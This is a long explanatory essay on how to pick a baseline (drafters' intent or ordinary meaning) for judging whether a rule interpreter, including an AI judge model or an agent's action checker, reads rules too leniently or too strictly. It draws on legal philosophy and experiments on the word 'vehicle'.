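# Choosing the Baseline for a Neutral Rule Interpreter

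## What it means for a rule interpreter to be neutral

A rule interpreter decides whether a given act breaks a written rule. Judges do this with statutes, referees with the laws of a game and office clerks with expense policies, and language models now do it with the lists of rules that companies write for them. People generally want an interpreter to be neutral, but neutrality is hard to measure. To claim that an interpreter reads a rule too loosely or too tightly, one has to compare its readings with a baseline, which is a set of readings treated as correct. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several baselines, and these can differ, so the same interpreter may look lenient against one and strict against another.

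### Why written rules need interpreting

The usual example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, which the English legal philosopher Hart introduced in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car. It is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane, since each shares some features with a car and lacks others. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra, because the open question is whether the general word applies at all, and the facts do not come already classified, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

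Hart thought most applications of most rules are easy. As Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who he thought had spent so long with difficult appeal cases that they mistook them for typical ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses another of Hart's comparisons, the scorer in a game, who applies the scoring rule without making it. An interpreter can act as a scorer in the core of a rule, but applying the rule and making it are harder to separate in the penumbra.

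In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart used "open texture" to mean that a rule's words leave some cases unsettled however carefully anyone drafts them. He gave two reasons why better drafting cannot prevent this. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not yet decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The drafters had decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding cars and buses, but they never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy. Their aim is indeterminate in this case, and whoever rules on the toy car makes it more determinate.

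Canons, rigid definitions and precedent can all shrink the penumbra. Canons are general maxims about how to read legal texts, but Hart pointed out that they also consist of general words and need interpreting themselves. A drafter can fix a rigid definition of "vehicle" and hold to it whatever happens, which in Hart's phrase settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", and bans things the drafter would have been glad to allow. Precedent works better. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to AI alignment, describes how decided cases build up around a disputed phrase until a new dispute can be placed among them, though somebody still had to decide the first case without any precedent.

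Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. Two careful people with no stake in the memorial can therefore agree on every fact about the truck and still reach opposite verdicts, because one goes by the rule's words and the other by its purpose.

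### Where language models do the interpreting

*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (Licato, 2021) extends the problem of interpretation to machines. Laws, regulations, contracts and even simple orders are full of open-textured terms, so a system must be able to reason about such terms to follow these rules. Licato argues that a more basic question is which interpretation the system should count as correct. His answer is the one with the best support from arguments that are hardest to defeat. In 2021 this was largely a question about future systems, but language models now interpret rules routinely.

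The first is training. Developers use a judge model, which is a language model, to decide whether a response or action complies with a rule. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises a draft response using a principle drawn at random from a written list, and the drafting model revises it. Later, a judge picks whichever of two responses fits a principle better, and those picks are used to train the final model. The judge's interpretation of the principles therefore affects how the final model behaves. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which a judge can read as covering only physical injury, or as also covering hurt feelings and damaged reputations.

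The second place is the control of AI agents, which carry out tasks by, for example, running commands and editing files. An agent with written limits has to interpret them before it acts, and often a second model checks its interpretation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated checker reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes documentation saying that the checker reads the conversation and decides whether each action matches what the user asked for. It comes with a long set of default rules, and users can add their own. Anthropic's configuration guide describes the checker as blocking anything irreversible,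 destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Like any other words, these have borderline cases, such as whether it is destructive to overwrite a file when there is a backup from last week.

Such a checker can permit an act that the baseline forbids (a false permission) or forbid an act that the baseline permits (a false prohibition). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checker may let some risky actions through, for instance when the user's intent is ambiguous, and may occasionally block harmless ones.

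### Disinterested, impartial, without lean

When people call an interpreter neutral they may have any of three properties in mind.

Calling an interpreter neutral may mean that it is disinterested, with nothing to gain or lose from which reading wins. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company is not disinterested. It is less obvious what counts as a stake for a language model, but a reasonable candidate is anything in its training or instructions that rewards one outcome. By that definition, an agent told to finish a job by noon has a stake when it must also decide whether a rule blocks the job.

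People who call an interpreter neutral may instead mean that it is impartial and gives the same reading whoever benefits. A clerk who approves the manager's late expense claims but rejects the trainee's is partial. One can test for this by swapping the names on the forms and seeing whether the decisions change, without having a view on how late a claim may be.

In the remaining sense, an interpreter is neutral if its decisions don't lean towards permitting or forbidding. It leans if, over many cases, its decisions are on balance more permissive than the baseline (lenient) or more restrictive (strict). This sense is undefined without a baseline.

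An interpreter can easily have one of these properties without the others. A referee with no money on the match and no favourite team is disinterested and impartial, but may still be strict because of a belief in calling every foul. A clerk who wrongly approves ten claims from friends and wrongly rejects ten from strangers has no overall lean towards approving or rejecting, but nobody would call her neutral. A parent who referees a daughter's match has a stake in the result, but may read the rules against the daughter's team to compensate.

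Language models are real examples of the first kind. He and colleagues had five models judge a chatbot's past conversations against 56 rules. None of the five had a stake in the answers, yet each tended to favor one style of reading, by an amount that varied with the model and the rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judge models were mostly more lenient about a rule when it appeared in a long list than when it appeared alone, though the longer list gave them no stake in the answer. Removing an interpreter's stake is worth doing for other reasons, but it doesn't determine how the interpreter will read a rule.

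### Four candidates for the baseline

The first candidate is drafters' intent, what the drafters meant the rule to require or the purpose they meant it to serve. The second is ordinary meaning, what the words convey to ordinary speakers. Many US judges start from ordinary meaning, according to *Speaking of Language* (2026), and experimenters have studied it using Hart's word "vehicle". The third is an annotator panel, a group of people who label cases as permitted or forbidden under the rule and whose labels are combined into a verdict. The fourth is a balance of costs, the reading that minimizes the total harm from wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding.

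### Lean and error rate

Once a baseline is in place, lean is the difference between two quantities: the share of cases that the interpreter permits, minus the share that the baseline permits. A positive figure means lenient and a negative one means strict. The same number comes out of the two kinds of error. An interpreter permits everything that the baseline permits, less its false prohibitions, plus its false permissions, so

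$$\text{lean} = \frac{\text{false permissions} - \text{false prohibitions}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

The error rate adds where lean subtracts:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false permissions} + \text{false prohibitions}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

An invented example shows why the choice of baseline matters. A company gives an AI agent access to its sales database along with the rule "Do not change customer records without approval". Many actions are easy to judge, such as deleting an account that nobody mentioned, which plainly breaks the rule. Others are arguable, such as correcting a misspelt street name, merging two entries for the same person, or editing a record after a manager wrote "looks fine, tidy it up" in a chat. Suppose the company gives an interpreter 100 of these disputed actions and it permits 60, while the drafters of the rule would have permitted 45, ordinary readers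 70 and a panel of annotators 60.

| Baseline | Disputed actions that the baseline permits | Lean of an interpreter that permits 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters' intent | 45 | +15 (lenient) |
| Ordinary meaning | 70 | −10 (strict) |
| Annotator panel | 60 | 0 (without lean) |

The 60 permissions are the same in every row, but the interpreter is too lenient by 15 against one baseline, too strict by 10 against another, and neither against a third. The balance of costs has no row because it gives no count until someone assigns a weight to each kind of error.

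Lean gives a minimum for the error rate but little other information about it, so the interpreter could still make many errors despite the zero in the last row. Suppose the interpreter and the panel differ on 20 of the 100 actions, with the interpreter permitting ten merges that the panel forbids and forbidding ten spelling corrections that the panel permits. The lean is zero, but the error rate is 20%. When both sides permit 60 actions, the number of errors can be as low as zero or as high as 80, because the interpreter could permit all 40 actions that the panel forbids and forbid 40 of the 60 that the panel permits. The lean of 15 relative to the drafters means there are at least 15 errors, and there could be as many as 95.

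The two figures also point to different repairs. An interpreter that is lenient by 15 may need only to be made slightly more cautious. Making an interpreter slightly more cautious or more lenient doesn't help if it makes ten errors each way, because the change trades errors of one kind for errors of the other. Liao and colleagues use a similar pair of measures for judge models, a signed difference in how often a judge finds a rule violated and an unsigned rate of inconsistent verdicts. They compare a judge's verdicts with the same judge's verdict on each rule taken separately, and they note that the rulebook they used, OpenAI's published specification for its models, has no "ground truth" to measure against.

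Lean also depends on the choice of cases. If the company adds 9,900 routine actions on which everyone agrees, the lean against the drafters drops from 15% to 0.15%, although the interpreter's judgments have not changed. Lawyers know the opposite problem, which is that they see mostly unusual cases. Schauer recalls the realist Karl Llewellyn's remark that cases which reach court are about as representative of ordinary disputes as sleeping sickness is of normal life. Comparing two interpreters' leans only makes sense on the same set of cases, and a figure for disputed cases does not estimate how an interpreter performs over a working day.

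### Why "broad" does not mean "lenient"

Discussions of interpretation often sort readings into broad and narrow, but a broad reading can be either strict or generous. Reading a prohibition broadly makes it stricter, since the more things count as vehicles, the more things have to stay out of the park. For a permission, a broad reading allows more. One rule can contain both. In the rule about customer records, a broad reading of "change" includes adding a harmless note, which forbids more, while a broad reading of "approval" counts the manager's remark in the chat, which permits more. An interpreter that reads every word of that rule broadly could therefore end up lenient, strict or neither.

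The same thing happens in the rules that He and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's list. One forbids specific medical advice but allows general medical discussion, and similar rules cover legal and financial advice. Either half of the medical rule, read broadly, could cover a reply about the usual dose of a common painkiller. Other rules impose duties, such as supporting and encouraging life, liberty and personal security. A broad sense of "support" makes that duty easier to satisfy, while a broad sense of "liberty" may make it more demanding.

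He and colleagues found that all five of their judge models leaned towards broad readings overall, which could be mistaken for leniency. Their "Broad" instruction was to address the problem the rule was designed to solve, even if that meant departing from the literal text. Their "Narrow" instruction was to follow common dictionary meanings and not guess at intentions. The contrast is close to the one between Fuller and his reading of Hart, and in Fuller's example of the truck memorial, the narrow reading would forbid the memorial while the broad one would probably allow it. The study also recorded only which instruction a model's unguided verdict matched when the two led to opposite verdicts, not how often the model permitted something. To learn whether the five models were lenient, one would have to choose a baseline and then compare, for each rule, how many responses each model passed with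 how many the baseline would have passed.

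## Measuring against what the drafters intended

Under this baseline, the correct verdict on a disputed act is the one that follows from what the drafters meant. For centuries jurists held that one should read a law as its maker intended, and most continued to say so after assemblies had replaced monarchs as the main lawmakers. *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Brand's review of a book of the same name, notes that scholars and officials have increasingly challenged the idea over the past hundred years.

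### Why the author's meaning might be the correct one

The case for this baseline starts from everyday conversation. When someone asks a friend to meet her at her favorite restaurant, the friend tries to work out which restaurant she means. He hasn't understood her if he goes to a different one that also fits her words.

The legal scholar Ekins argues in *Objects of Interpretation* that laws work the same way. An interpreter has to understand the act of someone with the authority to make a rule, who used certain words, on a certain occasion and for certain reasons, to convey a decision. Without that person there is only a string of words. An interpreter can give those words any meaning an imaginary speaker might have had, but Ekins says that doing so makes the interpreter the author.

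His argument rests on authority as well as language. People follow a rule because its drafters were entitled to make the choice it records, so an interpreter who substitutes a better meaning is making their choice for them. Ekins accepts that disobedience is sometimes right, but treats it as a separate decision that comes after understanding the rule. His example of an employee taking orders from a supervisor is close to the position of an AI agent with instructions. The employee may refuse an unlawful order, and may find it convenient to say "I thought you meant X", but the excuse doesn't change what the supervisor meant. Ekins is answering the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks judges may choose whichever method of interpretation has the best consequences.

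The philosopher Soames defends a similar baseline in *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*. He argues that the content of a law is roughly what the lawmakers asserted or stipulated by adopting the text, which can differ from what its sentences mean. His example is *Smith v. United States* (1993), in which a man had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. The statute added five years to the prison sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug-trafficking crime, and a majority of the Supreme Court held that trading a gun counts as using it. Justice Scalia dissented, pointing out that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's on display in the hall.

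Soames thinks the majority was right about the words, since the phrase "uses a firearm" leaves open how the person uses it, but that Scalia was right about the law. On his account, Congress relied on its readers to fill that gap with "as a weapon" and enacted that completed thought. The majority's reading was therefore too strict when measured against what Congress stipulated.

This baseline is easier to use for many AI rules than for statutes, which may have hundreds of authors, all of them dead. The rule "Do not change customer records without approval" may have three authors who work in the same office, and a user who adds a rule to a coding agent's settings is often still available to ask. Such drafters also leave emails and earlier versions, and some AI developers write in their rulebooks how they want the rules read. A company that wants to measure lean can give its drafters the same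 100 disputed actions as the interpreter and compare the answers. This gets closer to intent than a survey of what other people think the drafters intended.

### Meaning, expected results and purpose

The drafters' "intent" can mean what they meant to convey, the results they expected in particular cases, or their purpose. Soames separates meaning from purpose with the example of a town council that, worried about a series of sexual assaults, makes it an offense for children to accept car rides from strangers on the way to or from school. The council means to convey that such rides are now forbidden, and its purpose in forbidding them is to reduce assaults.

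Expected results are different again, because drafters can be wrong about what their own rule does. Suppose the company's AI agent runs a nightly job that shortens long delivery notes in the customer records to fit on a label. The drafters meant "change" to cover any edit to a stored record, and they told the staff so. They also expected the nightly job to carry on as before, because they believed it worked on a copy of the records, but it edits the originals. They announced that the rule's purpose was to stop the company from losing customer information. Tonight the job is due to shorten 1,000 notes. The database will keep the full text of 900 of them and lose part of the other 100. Nobody has approved the job.

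| What "intent" refers to | Edits permitted tonight |
|---|---|
| The meaning the drafters meant to convey | 0 |
| The result they expected | 1,000 |
| The purpose they had | 900 |

An interpreter that allows the 900 harmless edits is neutral when measured against the drafters' purpose, too lenient by 900 edits when measured against their meaning, and too strict by 100 edits when measured against their expectations. The claim that an interpreter "follows the drafters' intent" is therefore too vague to test.

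The results the drafters expected are the weakest candidate for the baseline. Ekins mentions a widely shared view among scholars that expected results should not be decisive, because what people expect a rule to do is distinct from what the rule means. Soames gives a reason in discussing the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. On his reading, its framers guaranteed the rights of citizens, whatever those might be at a given time, so the guarantee can cover rights that nobody had in mind in 1868. The drafters' expectations are still useful as evidence of what they meant. If they had known how the nightly job worked and still expected it to continue, that would suggest they hadn't meant "change" to cover it.

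Soames puts meaning before purpose. He lets an interpreter turn to purpose only when the meaning is too vague to settle the case, when equally authoritative rules conflict, or when the rule produces an absurd result that nobody foresaw and that doesn't serve its purpose. The interpreter should then make the smallest change to the rule that removes the problem and best serves the purpose. In his example, a high-school student who is late for her job accepts a ride from a harmless old lady who works in the school cafeteria. The student has broken the ordinance, but a magistrate could defensibly narrow it and let her off.

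The 900 harmless edits are a little like Susan's ride, since blocking them protects no information, but the result is hardly absurd when someone can approve the job in the morning. The drafters may also have chosen broad words deliberately. Soames imagines that his council considered banning rides from "dangerous strangers" and decided against it, because children would then have to judge who was dangerous. A company may likewise not want its agent to judge which edits lose information. On Soames's approach, the better verdict is probably that all 1,000 edits have to wait.

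When an interpreter turns to purpose, it also has to describe the purpose at the right level of detail. The council wanted to reduce sexual assaults, which could be described more broadly as reducing harm to residents. Soames insists on the more specific description. Under the broader one, a magistrate could convict Susan because the shop where she works is in a dangerous area and might be robbed. In the company's case, the purpose is to avoid losing customer information. An interpreter that described it as "protecting the company" could justify forbidding nearly anything.

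### Whether several drafters can have one intention

Most skepticism about intent arises because groups write laws. The members of a parliament may have different intentions, or none, when they vote for the same words. *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Lincoln's Inn, 2020) lists several judges and scholars who want to do without the concept, and reports that Australia's High Court has called it a fiction with no useful purpose.

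The problem can arise even in a small group. Suppose an agent moves a salesperson's notes on customer calls into an archive folder without approval. The rule forbids this if moving the notes counts as a change and the notes count as customer records. The company asks the rule's three drafters what they intended.

| | Is it a change? | Is it to customer records? | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
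| Drafter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Drafter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each drafter's own views are consistent. Two of the three drafters say that the agent made a change, and two say that it was to customer records. Together, these majority views imply that the rule forbids the act, but two of the three drafters would permit it.

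*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses the same pattern in a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on the conclusion, but loses if it counts votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. The paper also proves a general theorem, which assumes that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition at issue or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). No procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments will have the same three properties. Majority voting on each question meets those conditions, so a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes overrule a majority of its members on some question.

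The two ways of counting give different baselines, and therefore different measures of lean. In the earlier example, the drafters would have permitted 45 of 100 disputed actions and the interpreter permitted 60, a lean of +15. Suppose the 45 came from votes on the outcome, and the drafters split on ten of those actions in the way the table shows. Counting condition by condition makes those ten prohibited, so the baseline falls to 35 and the lean rises to +25, even though neither the interpreter nor any drafter has changed an answer.

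The direction of the shift depends on the form of the rule. When a prohibition requires every condition to hold, counting by condition can only make the baseline stricter or leave it unchanged, because any majority that would forbid an act also affirms each condition. When any one condition is enough, counting by condition can only make the baseline more lenient or leave it unchanged. The gap can also be wider than two votes to one, as in List and Pettit's example with three premises, where a majority supports each premise but nobody supports the conclusion.

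Ekins replies, in the book that Brand reviews, that a group's intention is not a tally of its members' private intentions. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he distinguishes a legislature's standing intention from its particular ones. All members share the standing intention to consider proposals for changing the law and to decide on them by an agreed procedure. A particular intention forms around each proposal they adopt. Even a member who votes against a bill takes part in this because, as Brand explains, she intends the bill to become law if enough of her colleagues vote for it. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* compares this kind of group to two people making sausage, one grinding the meat while the other stuffs the casings.

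On this reply, the three drafters jointly intended the proposal in front of them when they adopted the rule, together with the context needed to understand it. A poll about the archive folder months later collects three opinions about what that proposal covered. One or two of the drafters may be mistaken about it, as people can be about an agreement they signed.

The reply is persuasive that a group can intend something, but less so about how anyone could find out what it intends. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, report that Ekins takes a proposal to mean what a reasonable sole legislator, attending to the context, would be likely to mean by it. They object that he doesn't explain how this imaginary legislator reasons or what connects her to the real legislature. Brand makes the related complaint that the more an interpreter idealizes the drafters, the less their intent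 affects the interpretation, until "intent" is only another name for good legal reasoning. This is a serious defect in a baseline, because two testers who have to imagine a reasonable drafter before they can count anything may well arrive at different counts.

Other ways to fix a group's intention rely less on imagination. Collins and Tan derive it from the group's procedures and what those procedures produce. For the Australian parliament, that includes explanatory memoranda, ministers' speeches, committee reports and existing statutes. For a company, the equivalent would be the announcement of the rule, the agreed minutes and its other rules. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, instead defends counting individual members' intentions. He points out that the mathematical problems with voting also affect courts and elections, yet nobody concludes that courts don't reach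 decisions. That seems right, but a company still has to choose between the two counts, and it has to do so before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick the count that gives the lean it prefers.

### Cases that nobody considered

Even a single drafter may have had no view about the case in dispute. Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent work, calls this the "no mind" problem. Hart's toy car in the park is an example. Brand agrees that unforeseen cases are a problem for a lone ruler as well as an assembly, but he adds that a lone ruler is more likely to have a definite intention, since people contradict themselves less often than they contradict one another. In that respect, a rule with one author makes a better baseline than one written by a committee.

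Defenders of intent answer that an intention can cover cases nobody pictured. Ekins uses Fuller's example of a statute that makes it an offense to sleep in a railway station. According to Law & Liberty, Ekins holds that the statute doesn't cover a tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a train, even if no legislator thought of such a case. The legislators took for granted their legal tradition's requirement that a crime involve a voluntary act and a guilty mind. The drafters of the customer-records rule similarly took for granted that reading a record wouldn't require approval, and they obviously didn't mean to require it even if opening a record automatically updates its "last viewed" date and so changes the record.

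This answer works as long as the drafters' shared assumptions settle the case, but beyond that there may be no intention to recover. Ekins accepts this for vague rules, and says that making a vague rule precise deals with the consequences of its meaning, which is a different task from finding the meaning. Soames gives both tasks to the interpreter, and says it should make the rule precise by following the reasons that the lawmakers gave in public. Neither claims that the drafters had an answer in mind for every case.

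### Drafters with a stake in the answer

Drafters who are asked what they meant after something has gone wrong may have a stake in the answer. Suppose an agent merges two customer entries and an order goes missing as a result. The company asks the sales manager who wrote the rule whether merging needed approval. She knows better than anyone else what she meant, but she now has an interest in saying yes, because that would mean the agent broke her rule, while a no would mean her rule had a gap.

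US courts have a version of this problem, since federal agencies write regulations and then argue about what they mean. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to abandon its practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. Justice Gorsuch preferred that courts interpret the regulation independently. He objected that deference makes judges subordinate their own views of the law "to those of a political actor" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie*). The majority dealt with this danger by limiting deference. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), a court must first make a real effort to decide whether the regulation has more than one reasonable meaning, and must check that the agency's reading is the considered judgment of the agency as a whole.

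The objection is a good reason not to treat a drafter's later answer as final, but it is a weaker reason to reject intent as a baseline. Ekins holds that the meaning of a document is fixed when its authors issue it. On this view, what the sales manager meant was settled the day she issued the rule. What she says after the order goes missing is evidence of what she meant, and that evidence is weaker the more she stands to gain. A company can get better evidence by asking its drafters about sample cases before anything goes wrong, and it can give more weight to notes from the time of drafting than to later recollections. Soames similarly tells interpreters to look for the reasons lawmakers gave in public and to ignore their private motives, such as a wish to please donors.

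Drafters who dislike what their rule turns out to mean can also amend it. Tan describes an Australian case in which a court held that a section of the Migration Act did not exclude certain common-law rules of fairness. Parliament responded by amending the Act, and the minister explained that the Act's own requirements would now apply to all visa applications. The sales manager can likewise amend the rule, and the new wording can govern later merges without changing what the old wording meant when the agent acted.

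### Reading without lean when the evidence is thin

Often an interpreter can't ask anyone what the drafters intended and has little evidence of it. Suppose it faces 100 disputed edits with only the rule and a two-line announcement. Based on this evidence, there is a 70% chance that the drafters meant to forbid any given edit. If the interpreter always chooses the more likely reading, it forbids all 100. About 30 of those will be false prohibitions, so its lean is about −30 and its error rate is about 30%.

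The interpreter could remove the lean by permitting 30 of the edits, but it can't tell which 30, so it would have to pick at random. About 21 of those 30 would then be false permissions, and about 21 of the 70 it still forbids would be false prohibitions. The lean would fall to zero on average, but the error rate would rise to 42%. Nobody should want an interpreter to do this. An interpreter can make the best possible use of thin evidence and still lean, if the evidence in most of its doubtful cases favors the same side. If it also had 100 edits that each had a 70% chance of being one the drafters meant to permit, its errors on the two sets would roughly cancel out.

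To reduce lean and errors together, the interpreter has to gather more evidence from the announcement, the earlier versions and the neighboring rules, and ask a drafter when these leave the matter nearly even. Asking every time would bring back the interruptions that automated checking is supposed to remove, so the interpreter should save its questions for acts that can wait and apply each answer to later cases of the same kind. Forbidding whatever is unclear may be prudent, but it doesn't replace this evidence, because it makes the interpreter strict relative to this baseline whenever the drafters would have permitted some of the unclear acts.

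If the drafters had no intention about a case, this baseline can't classify any reading of it as correct or mistaken. A tester should leave such cases out of the count or say openly that they were judged by the drafters' purpose instead. An interpreter that meets such a case should report that it found no intention and pass the question to someone with the authority to make the rule, whose answer will be a new piece of drafting. If it has to act before anyone replies, it can follow Soames and settle only as much of the question as the case requires, in whichever way best serves the drafters' announced purpose.

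## Measuring against ordinary meaning

Under this baseline, the correct verdict follows from what the rule's words convey to ordinary speakers of the language. The word "change" in the sales manager's rule means what the people who read the rule would understand by it, regardless of what she had in mind when she wrote it or now remembers having in mind.

### Why the public's reading might be the correct one

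The best argument for ordinary meaning is that it is fair to the people a rule binds. A new salesperson can read "Do not change customer records without approval" on her first day and plan her work around it, but she has no access to the drafters' discussions. If they privately meant "change" to include moving notes to an archive, and most readers wouldn't take it that way, disciplining her for moving notes would punish her for failing to guess. Lee and Mouritsen, in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), quote the legal scholar William Eskridge, who thinks a society under the rule of law wants rules that citizens can know, whose application they can predict, and that officials can apply neutrally.

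Ordinary meaning also protects readers from drafters who change their minds. Nothing the sales manager says after an order goes missing can change how ordinary readers understood her words when she issued them.

Sensible drafters choose words their readers will understand, so drafters' intent and ordinary meaning usually agree. The choice between them matters mainly when drafters have chosen their words badly. Measuring against ordinary meaning then makes the drafter bear the consequences of the mistake, rather than the reader, who was in a worse position to avoid it.

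In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, a lecture he gave as an appeals judge, Kavanaugh (2018) also argues that judges should follow clear text wherever it leads, and that this principle is "neutral as a matter of politics and policy". The text may favor business in one case and labor in the next, but the judge's job is the same in both. Kavanaugh is claiming that the interpreter is impartial. The verdicts may still lean when measured against another baseline, such as what the drafters meant.

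The claim also assumes that interpreters can tell what a text means without consulting their own preferences, and Kavanaugh concedes that this is hard. US judges may turn to some other aids, such as the record of a law's passage, only when the text is ambiguous, but nobody has settled how clear a text must be to rule them out. Kavanaugh is satisfied when the text favors one reading by about 60 to 40 or 65 to 35, while he thinks some of his colleagues require 90 to 10. Even if they agreed on a number, they would have no reliable way to tell whether a given sentence reached it. Judges also decide whether a text is clear after they have read the arguments and know which outcome each answer leads to. Kavanaugh accepts that policy preferences can affect this decision without the judge noticing. To serve as a baseline, ordinary meaning needs a measure that doesn't depend on one person's impression.

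### Intuition, dictionaries, usage data and polls

The simplest method is for interpreters to consult their own sense of the language, but fluent speakers disagree. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man "carries" a firearm when he drives to a drug deal with a gun in the glove box. Each side had a plausible definition of the word, and the justices split five to four.

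A dictionary gives a judge evidence beyond the judge's own intuition, but it often lists several senses, and someone still has to choose among them. Lee, then a justice of Utah's Supreme Court, and Mouritsen, a practicing lawyer, want judges to use corpus linguistics as well. A corpus is a large searchable collection of text, such as several years of news articles. A judge can search it for the words that most often appear near the disputed word, and for sentences that use the disputed word. Lee and Mouritsen argue that this lets others check a judge's reasoning, because anyone can repeat the search.

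One can also ask people directly. Chief Justice Roberts suggested during argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary English speakers. Some judges have also begun to ask language models.

### How far dictionaries and usage data depart from ordinary judgments

Tobia, in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), checked whether people given dictionary definitions or usage data reach the same verdicts as people given neither. In his first experiment, 206 online participants judged whether each of ten things was a vehicle. The ten included a car, a bus, a bicycle, an airplane and a toy car. One group relied on their own understanding of the word. A second group saw a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission". A third group saw usage data: words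 that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "armored", and sample sentences from news reports.

Tobia presented the second and third groups' material as information about an invented word, "ailac", instead of "vehicle". He asked them whether each thing was an ailac, so that they had to rely on the material. Otherwise, someone might have classified a bus correctly from prior knowledge, and the correct answer would have been attributed to the definition.

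The dictionary group's answers were fairly close to the unaided group's, but the usage-data group's were not. Only about half of the people with usage data classified a bus as an ailac, and most of them left out bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most unaided people called vehicles.

The dictionary did well partly because most of the ten things really were vehicles in everyday speech. In a later experiment, Tobia added 15 more, including some that he expected to fit a broad definition without being vehicles in the ordinary sense, such as crutches, a zip line and a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. He asked 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public about all 25. This time the dictionary misled people too, and most of the judges who relied on it classified the baby carrier as a vehicle. Judges, students and the public gave very similar answers under each method. A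 last experiment, with 2,835 people, repeated the comparison for ten words, including "carry", "weapon", "labor" and "food". It used a different dictionary and corpus, and the gaps were again large.

To calculate an error rate, Tobia had to decide how many unaided people must call something a vehicle before it counts as one. He tried cutoffs of 50%, 75% and 90%. The bus passed all three, because every unaided judge called it a vehicle. Only 68% of the judges with usage data did, so their error rate for the bus was 32%. Across the last two experiments, the average error for both methods mostly fell between 20% and 35%, although individual averages ranged from about 17% to 51%. For the hardest item in a set, the error often reached 80–100%. With a cutoff of 50%, for instance, 81% of the judges with usage data were wrong about the airplane.

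Tobia points out that these figures don't estimate how often real judges go wrong, because real judges also know the word and its context. The figures would also be above zero for readers with no aid. People divided about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so by the same calculation an unaided reader would be "wrong" about it roughly half the time. Tobia therefore also reports a less strict measure, the difference between the percentages of unaided and aided people who say yes. For judges, it averages 22.4% for both methods.

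The choice of cutoff affects which method looks worse, as the judges' results show.

| Share of unaided judges who must call a thing a vehicle | Average error with usage data | Average error with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| 75% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 50.8% |

The two methods are equally bad with a cutoff of 50%, but the dictionary is more than twice as bad with a cutoff of 90%, even though the judges' answers are the same in every row. This is because a higher cutoff removes doubtful items from the category, which favors whichever method includes less.

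### Why dictionaries read wide and usage data narrow

Tobia explains the gap using a finding from psychology that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but people classify the robin faster. He asked 82 people how far they agreed that each of the original ten things was a "prototypical" vehicle, and how far they agreed that it was "technically" a vehicle. He then compared these ratings with the verdicts from his first experiment. The usage-data verdicts correlated more strongly with the "prototypical" ratings (0.93) than with the "technically" ratings (0.72), while the dictionary verdicts correlated more strongly with the "technically" ratings (0.95) than with the "prototypical" ratings (0.58). With only ten things to compare, the evidence is fairly thin, and the usage-data result is not significant at the conventional threshold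 on the stricter of two tests.

There are also other reasons to find the explanation plausible. A definition has to cover every member of a category, so it states a feature they all share, which things outside the category may also have. If a vehicle is defined as a means of carrying something, the definition also covers a zip line. Usage data reflect what people write about, and people mostly use "vehicle" for cars. Someone writing about a bicycle will usually call it a "bicycle", so bicycles rarely turn up near the word "vehicle" even though most people would agree that they are vehicles. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the inference that a word doesn't cover something because that use is missing from the data.

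The choice of method can therefore bias an interpreter toward strictness or leniency. Under a ban on vehicles, an interpreter who uses a dictionary will tend to be stricter than ordinary judgments, and one who uses usage data will tend to be more lenient. Under a permission, the directions reverse. An interpreter who used the same method for every rule could look consistent and still be biased in one direction if the rulebook consisted mostly of prohibitions.

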